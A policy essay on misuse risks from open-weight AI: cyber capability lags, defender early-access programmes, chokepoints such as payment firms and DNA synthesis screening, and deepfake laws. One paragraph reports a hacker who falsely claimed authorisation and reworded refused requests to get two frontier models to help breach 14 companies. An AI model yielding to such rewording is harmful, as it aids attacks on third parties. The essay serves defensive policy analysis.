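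*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, another open model, well below the newest closed models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the testers set 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The strongest closed models ran code of their choice in 20 of them on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Yet Kimi K3 did complete a simulated network attack, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which ability we look at.

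Attackers don't wait long after an open model is released. Nine days after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get the model to help with hacking.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that the two OpenAI models had taken over a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was responding, and a misconfigured router made protected machines easier to reach than AISI had intended. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra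 in September, so if open models stay six or seven months behind, one could match it by about March or April 2027.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it let organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) names Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the security company Palo Alto Networks as two that did so.

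Mozilla has published the clearest numbers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. After getting Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to Mozilla's improved techniques for directing models and filtering out bad reports. The number of fixes also doesn't show how many serious flaws remain.

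OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. In *A year to fix security*, the software blogger jyn describes both programmes as attempts to fix flaws before the capability became open, and thinks they did a lot of good. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using their best models for writing exploits. Z.ai tried a small version of the same idea with an open model, GLM-5.3, holding back its weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it.

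Much of the world's software has no organization like Mozilla to maintain it. Volunteers maintain a lot of the open-source code that companies rely on, and they may not have time to read hundreds of bug reports, even accurate ones. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, an initiative to help with this problem.

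A fix also doesn't protect users who haven't installed it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months because some people are slow to update. Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017, and NotPetya was still using that flaw to spread in late June. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it infected some patched machines.

AI makes slow updates more dangerous because it can help attackers use a published fix to find and exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that could run an attacker's code from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

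By October, an open model, GLM-5.3, could do something similar. Epoch AI reported that it had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in Firefox's source code but hadn't yet sent them to users. The tests weren't identical, but they suggest that this ability went from closed to open in about six months, close to the average lag.

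According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. A browser that updates itself can come close to that speed. A hospital with an old scanner, or a utility whose control software can't stop running, will find it much harder. Early access therefore protects Firefox users far better than it protects critical infrastructure.

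It isn't yet clear whether the 2026 buffer was long enough. In late October, people began talking about "Black October" after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that cyber incident responders were under strain. Lambert reads that as the system working, because more people were trying to patch the internet, but he expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

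The delay before an open copy appears also gives less protection if attackers can misuse the closed models. Uren describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was careless enough to edit his CV on the server he was attacking from. He told the models that his targets had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each refusal by rewording. Requiring users to register should help, because a request for an exploit looks much the same whoever sends it.

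### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government also briefly tried to control access to these models. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House issued an executive order in early June that set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. According to Anthropic, many openly available models shared the vulnerability that triggered the Mythos ban.

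A few weeks is a substantial part of a four-to-seven-month buffer, so such a delay could be worth having if defenders used it. But if a worldwide ban also applies to defenders, they lose the same weeks as everyone else. The restrictions also did not affect Chinese developers, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a government without the staff or standards to judge a model will keep alternating between doing nothing and banning it.

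### Defences that take longer

Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead may have been all defenders needed against Mythos. They doubt such a short lead would work for biology, because vaccines, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take a long time to prepare.

In December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus, Britain authorised the first vaccine to complete large trials. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but longer than any lag in the table, and many people in poorer countries waited at least another year for a dose. Developers also can't design a vaccine for a particular engineered virus until they know what the virus is. They can use the buffer to prepare in general, for instance by building spare manufacturing capacity or working on drugs that act against many viruses.

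Screening orders for synthetic DNA should be quicker to put in place, since the technology exists and some suppliers already use it. The delay is mostly political. President Biden's executive order on AI called for screening rules in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In July 2026, 33 months after Biden's order, Leicht and Phillips-Robins still listed synthesis screening among the things governments might need to set up. The same amount of time passed between the release of Stable Diffusion and the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

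The biology buffer may have started early enough to make up for some of this. In 2025, Toner thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The Boston laboratory trial later found that that year's models probably helped beginners only a little, so the warning seems to have come early. Defenders need early warnings, but politicians may find them easier to ignore when nothing has happened yet. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so an open biology model may not arrive on the same schedule.

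### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep these abilities from terrorists, much as they try to do with nuclear material. It proposes that governments track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, that developers protect the weights of their best models from theft, and that companies build safeguards that detect and block malicious use. It compares chips to uranium because both are scarce physical inputs that states can count.

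Toner agrees with them that AI could make attacks much easier, that some people will try them, and that even a single attack could be catastrophic. She objects to trying to permanently keep a given level of capability from spreading, because the controls would have to become more intrusive every year while working less well. Export controls can slow a country that wants hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. She favours delaying open releases for a while, provided people spend the time on large defensive projects. She suspects that many supporters of non-proliferation, if pressed, would say they want a delay of a year or two.

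Some people reply to Toner that defenders will always have the better model and can use it against attackers who have last year's. Toner thinks this will sometimes work. It should work best for software, where a maintainer with a better model can find the flaw first and release a fix. A better model may also design a vaccine faster, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer the vaccine.

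Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 work on marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, put more weight on resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect non-proliferation to delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. They also consider it brittle because it relies on one chokepoint, so a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. When computer worms appeared, the response was to improve browsers, operating systems and patching, not to restrict access to computers. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps.

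Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition to the internet was rough, with 15-year-olds able to take down major websites. They call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies remain poorly defended. They also acknowledge the main weakness of their plan, which is that resilience requires many agencies and organisations to work together, and the US government is bad at that. The government has spent years on DNA screening rules, and showing that pandemic preparation would be cheaper than non-proliferation may not make it prepare any faster.

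For cyberattacks, the practical disagreement is fairly small. Toner wants short delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time if the government did it well. Uren is more pessimistic and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", but he too wants governments to concentrate on tightening security.

The choice is harder in biology, because a few months of delay won't be enough to finish the defences, though it would still lower the risk. Suppose a defence takes 36 months to build and the buffer is six months, which leaves 30 months without protection. At a 0.2% risk per month, the chance of an attack in that time is about 5.8%. Another six months of buffer would reduce it to about 4.7%. Someone who considers 4.7% intolerable has to argue either for restrictions that last for years, with the intrusion that Toner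 describes, or for starting on the defences long before any model makes them urgent.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that people worried about AI should save their political capital until there has been a small disaster, because the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once one has begun. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median incident on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and the post predicts that the government will ban open weights as soon as someone uses AI to kill two people with anthrax.

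He raises the best objection himself, that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. He answers that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. The second answer seems shaky to me as a basis for biology policy, since a government could respond to a wave of hacking by improving its computer security. A ban after the first attack would also come too late for the model used in it. The ban could stop developers from releasing the next model, but anyone who had already downloaded this one would still have it.

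## Pressure on payment firms, hosts and suppliers

Someone who has downloaded an open model no longer needs its developer but may still need other companies. The owner of a nudify site needs payment firms and server hosts, and someone trying to make a virus may have to order DNA from a supplier. A company is a chokepoint if many people who misuse AI depend on it and it can refuse to serve them.

One of the best studies of chokepoints is about email spam. For three months in 2010, researchers followed the links in spam messages and bought goods from the advertised shops to see who handled the money. According to Schneier's *Spam as a Business* (2011), 13 banks handled 95% of the 76 orders the researchers could trace. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, explained that they were looking for the resource that mattered most to spammers' profits and would cost the most to replace. A spammer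 can register a new web address in minutes, but finding a new bank takes much longer.

A chokepoint works well under four conditions:

1. There are few providers, so a handful of refusals affects most misusers.
2. Misusers depend on what the providers sell.
3. A provider can recognise misuse from what it sees of its customers.
4. Misusers can't easily find a substitute.

### Civitai and the card processors

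Civitai, the model-sharing site, depended on card payments. Its users bought a currency called Buzz to generate images. In 2024 they also trained 446,000 small add-on files for image models on the site, according to company figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

Under pressure from payment firms, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It also stopped people from making money on content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find. These changes didn't satisfy its card processor, which stopped handling its payments on May 23, 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Around the same time, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people, citing the payment firms and new laws.

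404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily". But users expecting the ban had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, and Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that the users then put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues also describe a separate website for archiving Civitai's content and evading its moderation.

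Other users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July, it announced that it was also restricting pornographic content and models of celebrities because of pressure from payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment firms can put the same pressure on any substitute that needs card payments. Hugging Face makes its money from things other than this content, so a payment firm would have to threaten a large, mostly respectable business over a small part of what it hosts.

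The pressure worked on Civitai because the company met all four conditions. It needed card payments, few firms could provide them, and anyone could see what the site offered. People using the models were in a different position because they could copy the files and use them without paying anyone.

Still, 5,000 files on a general-purpose host are harder to use than a site where someone can find a model and generate pictures with it in the browser. The extra effort probably deterred some casual misusers, though there is no good count of how many.

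Civitai later got card payments back by launching Civitai Green, a version of its site, with the payment company Stripe. It credited its improved moderation for the return. So a payment firm may achieve more by offering to take a site back than by cutting it off for good, because a site that hopes to return has a reason to check what its users upload.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes, the biggest website for sexual deepfakes, closed on May 5, 2025. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes a notice on the site's homepage, which said that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and also mentioned lost data. 404 Media didn't know which provider had left or why when it published *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week before the site closed, which may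 have worried the provider.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted posts on 4chan and two other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the closure and the new law, they combined other pornographic sections of each site into a comparison that had followed the same trend as the deepfake section beforehand.

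Posting increased on all three sites. On one, the deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and about 111 more newly active contributors. On another, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, while two related categories showed no significant change. 4chan's board for adult requests received about 3,300 extra posts a week. Of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read from that board, 86% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

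Some users of MrDeepfakes probably moved to other sites, but they can't easily account for an increase this large. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over its seven years, according to the paper, or about 130 a week. The 737 extra posts on one site are more than five times that. The increase there also began in March, before the closure. More people may have been making deepfakes anyway, and the study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the new law. It counted posts rather than viewers, so we don't know where most of the audience went.

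Even so, the study is poor evidence that closing the biggest site reduces the total. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point to an earlier American law against sex trafficking, after which two large sites for sex advertisements closed in 2018. Within months, advertisements and visits to offshore sites rose. MrDeepfakes itself opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

Nudify services have kept most of their suppliers. Ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Five of the ten used services from Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, and six let people log in with a Google account. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools since September 10. These companies could refuse this business but mostly hadn't, so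 the traffic figures are weak evidence of what would happen if they all refused.

### Private refusals and lawful material

Critics object to letting payment firms decide what people can publish. Unlike a court, a card processor can drop a customer because it dislikes the risk, without giving reasons or hearing both sides. Civitai's first round of bans, for example, covered fetish images whether or not they showed a real person, and much of that material was probably lawful.

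Payment firms have also been inconsistent about which customers they refuse. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe refused to serve adults who worked in the sex industry while it processed payments for sites, including Civitai, that people used to make non-consensual AI pornography.

The spam researchers faced a similar objection when they suggested that Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to the bank accounts of known spammers. According to Discover's *How to stop spammers*, they replied that such restrictions already applied to some online gambling payments. That precedent is good evidence that the idea is practical but weaker evidence that it is fair, because Congress had passed a law about gambling payments, whereas payment firms wrote their own rules for AI pornography.

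A better defence is that private companies can act faster than courts. A victim can't wait for a trial while a site sells fake nudes of her, and a company doesn't have to serve everyone. But this defence gets weaker when a refused business has fewer alternatives. If every processor follows the same two card networks, a mistaken refusal can destroy a lawful business. If a business can easily find another processor, a mistake does it little harm, but a justified refusal doesn't stop an abusive site for long either.

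Courts can use chokepoints too. In June 2026, the US government used warrants to seize the web addresses of two deepfake sites under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). A judge has to approve such a warrant, which answers much of the objection, but the seizures came 13 months after the act became law.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

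A company that makes synthetic DNA receives a sequence as a string of letters and sends back the physical molecule. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how suppliers like his own company check these orders. They first look for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If they find one, they investigate the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. They need the second check because a vaccine researcher can have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

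DNA suppliers can see misuse much more clearly than card processors can. A processor may see only that someone bought credits on a website, while a supplier sees exactly what DNA it is about to make. A supplier's refusal also leaves the customer without the DNA, because it is a physical product that can't be downloaded, whereas Civitai's users could save a banned model before it was removed.

Until recently, American suppliers screened orders mainly by choice. Many belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays some orders, and a supplier that skips it may win the customers a careful one turns away. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a forum post from before the latest American policy, says no country then legally required suppliers to screen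 orders or check customers.

The White House issued the new policy, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

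- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified
- verify its customers' identities
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The requirements are being phased in and won't fully apply until October 2027, so most of this protection is not yet in place as of December 2026.

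Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier with both federal and private customers may decide to screen them all, but the policy doesn't require it. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to cover every supplier. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for the industry, and the House has its own bill.

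Compulsory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports on an open letter asking Congress to require it, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Major American DNA suppliers have also endorsed legislation, although they would bear the cost, whereas AI leaders may find the rule easy to support because it would apply to other companies. Careful suppliers stand to gain from a rule that stops others from undercutting them.

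The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand also have screening initiatives, which Hopkins (2026) discusses in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

### Where screening fails

The most obvious way to avoid screening is to order from a supplier that doesn't do it. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which warns that customers could avoid an America-only system by ordering through more permissive countries. Hopkins's argument about market access partly answers this concern, because a foreign supplier might screen every order to keep its American business, but it might also screen only the American orders.

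Benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it. Under NSTM-6, new machines must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall is worried about the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or replace them.

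Detection is also imperfect. Most screening software compares orders with known threats, so it works best when an order resembles something in its database. Gammack warns that AI could help people design dangerous sequences that look less familiar. NIST is supposed to update the standards and test suppliers with simulated dangerous orders, but only if it gets the funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but points out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time.

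Some attackers may not need synthetic DNA. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter an organism without making its DNA from scratch. Gaps like these matter less because screening is not the only defence.

### Hosts, ransoms and software vendors

A cyber attacker can have far less contact with suppliers. An open model can run on the attacker's own computer, or on rented machines whose owner doesn't normally read customers' prompts. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical and that policy has to focus on the effects of misuse. Other companies can still obstruct an attack at a few points.

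| Control point | What a company can do | How attackers get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Shut down servers that control infected machines or hold stolen data | Use a host that ignores complaints, or a machine they have already hacked |
| Ransom payments | Refuse to pay, or refuse to turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money | Use a less careful exchange, or sell the stolen data |
| Software | Fix the flaw that the attack uses | Find another flaw, or a victim who hasn't installed the fix |

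Pressure on hosts used for cyber attacks faces some of the same problems as pressure on deepfake sites. A server rented for an attack looks much like any other until someone complains about it, and some hosts attract criminals by ignoring complaints. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned one such Russian host, Zservers, for supporting the ransomware group LockBit. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite studies in which criminal marketplace and cybercrime service activity recovered or moved after shutdowns, much as deepfake activity did.

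Ransom payments are a better target because they motivate a lot of cybercrime. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, usually in cryptocurrency, and the criminals eventually want money they can spend. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million after an attack led it to shut down a major fuel pipeline to the US East Coast. Investigators recovered about $2.3 million. In July 2025, the British government said it intended to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. If criminals believe such a ban will hold, they have less reason to attack a hospital, but a hospital they attack anyway loses one way to get its files back.

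Stopping payments does nothing against an attacker who doesn't want money. The NotPetya malware of 2017 was built to destroy data, though it displayed a ransom demand with an email address for victims to contact. Posteo, the German company that provided the address, closed it the same day. That would have ruined the business of criminals collecting ransoms, but NotPetya went on spreading without the email account.

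Software vendors can help against both kinds of attacker. A few of them control software that millions of people use, though they aren't chokepoints in the usual sense because they don't refuse service to anyone. When a vendor fixes a flaw, the fix protects only those who install it, but the vendor doesn't have to identify the attacker or know what the attacker wants. Payment firms and DNA suppliers, by contrast, have to pick out the bad customers from a much larger number of good ones.

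### Reducing misuse or catching every attempt

A payment firm can do a lot of good by acting against sexual deepfake sites, even if it misses many of them. A DNA supplier has very few dangerous customers, perhaps none in most years, but missing one could contribute to a pandemic.

ChinaTalk points out that a biosecurity system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically. Such a percentage can mislead, because nearly all DNA orders are harmless. If one order in a million is dangerous, a supplier that approves everything makes the right decision 99.9999% of the time. The useful measure is the share of dangerous orders that suppliers catch.

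The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders, and that each of these has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous one. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being refused and a 28% chance of getting the order. If the attacker can quietly try again elsewhere after a refusal, the chance that at least one of three suppliers fills the order is about 63%. If the first refusal leads to a police investigation that stops the attacker, the chance stays at 28%.

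The attacker might also know which suppliers don't screen, and then the 80% that do hardly matter. Monrad and colleagues therefore want suppliers' practices to be uncertain enough that an attacker can't tell which ones would let an order through. The same calculation supports the reporting rules in NSTM-6, which may do more good than a slightly better detection rate.

A 28% chance of getting the DNA is still alarming, but the attacker would then have to do the laboratory work, at which nearly all the beginners in the Boston trial failed. Imperfect screening can therefore still be worthwhile. It offers the least reassurance against a skilled team that needs only one order, and a state may be able to avoid it by making its own DNA.

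Dangerous DNA orders that a supplier misses are also harder to notice than deepfake sites that a payment firm misses. The payment firm will probably hear about a nudify site from victims or journalists, but the DNA supplier may hear nothing until people fall ill. Someone therefore has to test the supplier by sending it fake dangerous orders to see whether it catches them.

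## Criminal law, takedown duties and compensation

A legal backstop is law that acts after harm has occurred, when payment firms, hosts and suppliers have failed to stop someone. It can deter people by threatening punishment, remove harmful material, and compensate victims. A government can do one of these well and the others badly. For example, a court can imprison a man for posting fake nudes while copies stay online, or a website can delete the copies without anyone learning who posted them.

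### Prison for publishers

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main US federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sets criminal penalties and requires platforms to remove images, but gives victims no right to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists seven offences created by the law. Four cover publishing an intimate image, with separate offences for real and fake images and for adults and minors. The other three cover threats to publish, so prosecutors can charge a blackmailer who never posts anything.

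Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor up to three. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without consent and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. They must also show that the image isn't a matter of public concern, which protects some journalism.

Making a fake isn't an offence under the act unless the person publishes it or threatens to. Congress didn't define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could decide that sending a picture to one person doesn't count. That would leave a large gap in schools, where pupils can pass a picture from phone to phone.

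Prosecutors have begun to use the act. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), an article by a law firm that represents victims, describes an Ohio man who sent harassing messages, including real and AI-generated nudes, to at least six women. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison, but only two of those years were under the act. In New York, prosecutors charged two people with publishing 473 albums of deepfakes that showed about 140 women.

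A few cases like these won't deter someone who thinks the police will never find him. If one publisher in 1,000 serves the two-year maximum, the average punishment is about 18 hours in prison. If one in 50 does, it is about 15 days. Criminologists have generally found that raising the chance of getting caught deters people more than lengthening sentences. The act may still influence teenagers who regard a fake nude as a joke, since some of them may not know that publishing one is a crime.

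### Removal within 48 hours

When a person shown in an image sends a platform a valid removal request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The US Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this duty on May 19, 2026, and warned platforms of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

There is some evidence that legal pressure makes platforms act. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X and reported half of them as copyright violations, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to remove. X took those down within about a day. The researchers reported the rest under X's own rules against non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims who don't own the copyright a similar legal way to get images removed.

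It is less clear how well this works in practice. The FTC received 1,095 complaints about missed deadlines in less than a month, according to Legal 500, but by November it hadn't reported any resulting investigation or fine. London's *Paris Hilton Is Asking the House to Give Victims of Sexual Deepfakes* reports that the celebrity says that her team has had 73,000 sexual deepfakes of her taken down and that the 48-hour rule "doesn't always work". Few victims have a team to do this for them, and Indicator points out that many deepfakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages, which the victim can't see and so can't report.

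Platforms may also challenge the removal duty in court. The act's criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions". A court could conclude that Congress left deepfakes out of the removal duty. However, the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the FTC enforces the duty for both. A platform might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

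Critics worry more about the removal of lawful images. A platform that removes an image in good faith isn't liable even if the image was lawful, and the person who posted it has no right under the act to contest the removal, so the safest course for a platform is to delete whatever anyone complains about. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) warns that a government could exploit this to suppress speech it dislikes, and notes that Donald Trump told Congress he would use the bill for himself. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images, but the Congressional Research Service says the federal act differs from those laws mainly in its removal duty.

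Removing a deepfake has no real equivalent for a biological attack. A court can order a website to delete instructions or a model file, but this does nothing about a pathogen already released. In a cyberattack, the nearest equivalent is removing stolen data from a website, which helps the people whose data was stolen but does not repair the damaged systems.

### Suing the person responsible

A 2022 federal law lets people sue anyone who disclosed intimate images of them, for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. But the law doesn't mention altered or AI-generated images, and courts haven't settled whether it covers them. Some states have their own laws that let deepfake victims sue.

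According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks the bill, the act would let victims sue under federal law anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake of them, shared it, or asked for and received it. The defendant must have known that the victim didn't consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue and could do so under a pseudonym.

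The Senate has passed the bill unanimously twice, in 2024 and in January 2026, but the House hadn't voted on it when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol in November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* points out that the bill covers individuals and not the platforms that host the images. To be compensated, a victim therefore has to find out who made or shared the image, and that person has to have the money to pay.

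Good figures on how often either happens are hard to find, but there is some indirect evidence. In October 2026, the FTC (2026) sued Digital Forensics Corporation, a company that sold help to victims of sextortion. The company charged them between $1,499 and $20,000 each and promised, among other things, to identify the perpetrators, according to News 5 Cleveland's *FTC lawsuit alleges cybersecurity company defrauded customers out of $60 million*. The FTC alleges that the company took at least $60 million in three and a half years, failed to deliver what it promised and invented investigative reports. A judge has temporarily halted its business. If the allegations are true, thousands of victims paid the company to identify the perpetrators and it failed to do so.

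Victims of sexual deepfakes probably do better than this on average, because the culprit is often a classmate or former partner rather than a criminal gang abroad. But a culprit the victim knows may still be unable to pay. In 2023, a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted real intimate pictures of her. Her lawyer said that she was unlikely to collect the money, but that the verdict gave her back her good name. A fixed sum like $150,000 spares a victim from having to put a dollar value on her distress, but a 15-year-old defendant can't pay that much either.

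### From images back to generators

Because individual offenders are hard to find and often poor, governments have started to pursue the companies that supply them with tools. The FTC has written to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, warning that they appear to be violating the TAKE IT DOWN Act. These companies have more to lose than a teenage offender does. Legal 500 cites an estimate that nudify apps had reached 483 million downloads and earned over $122 million by April 2026.

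Other laws target AI tools and their developers. Arkansas's Act 827 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union has amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that people use to make NCII and child sexual abuse material, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. Companies that break the AI Act's bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

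This is again a preventive measure, and it comes more than four years after the release of Stable Diffusion. The EU can act against a company without waiting for a victim to complain. Neither law affects copies that people already have, but both give developers a reason to filter the next model.

"Reasonable safeguards" could require a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what courts accept. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer foreseeably contributes to abuse if it trains a realistic video generator on sexual content and publishes the weights without adequate safeguards. Foreseeability matters in negligence law. A developer can argue that the person who made the deepfake caused the harm by choosing to commit a crime, but this defence is weaker if any sensible developer would have expected the crime.

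A licence that prohibits misuse is a poor safeguard. Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms effectively unenforceable for open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Meta's open models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

### When it makes sense to wait for harm

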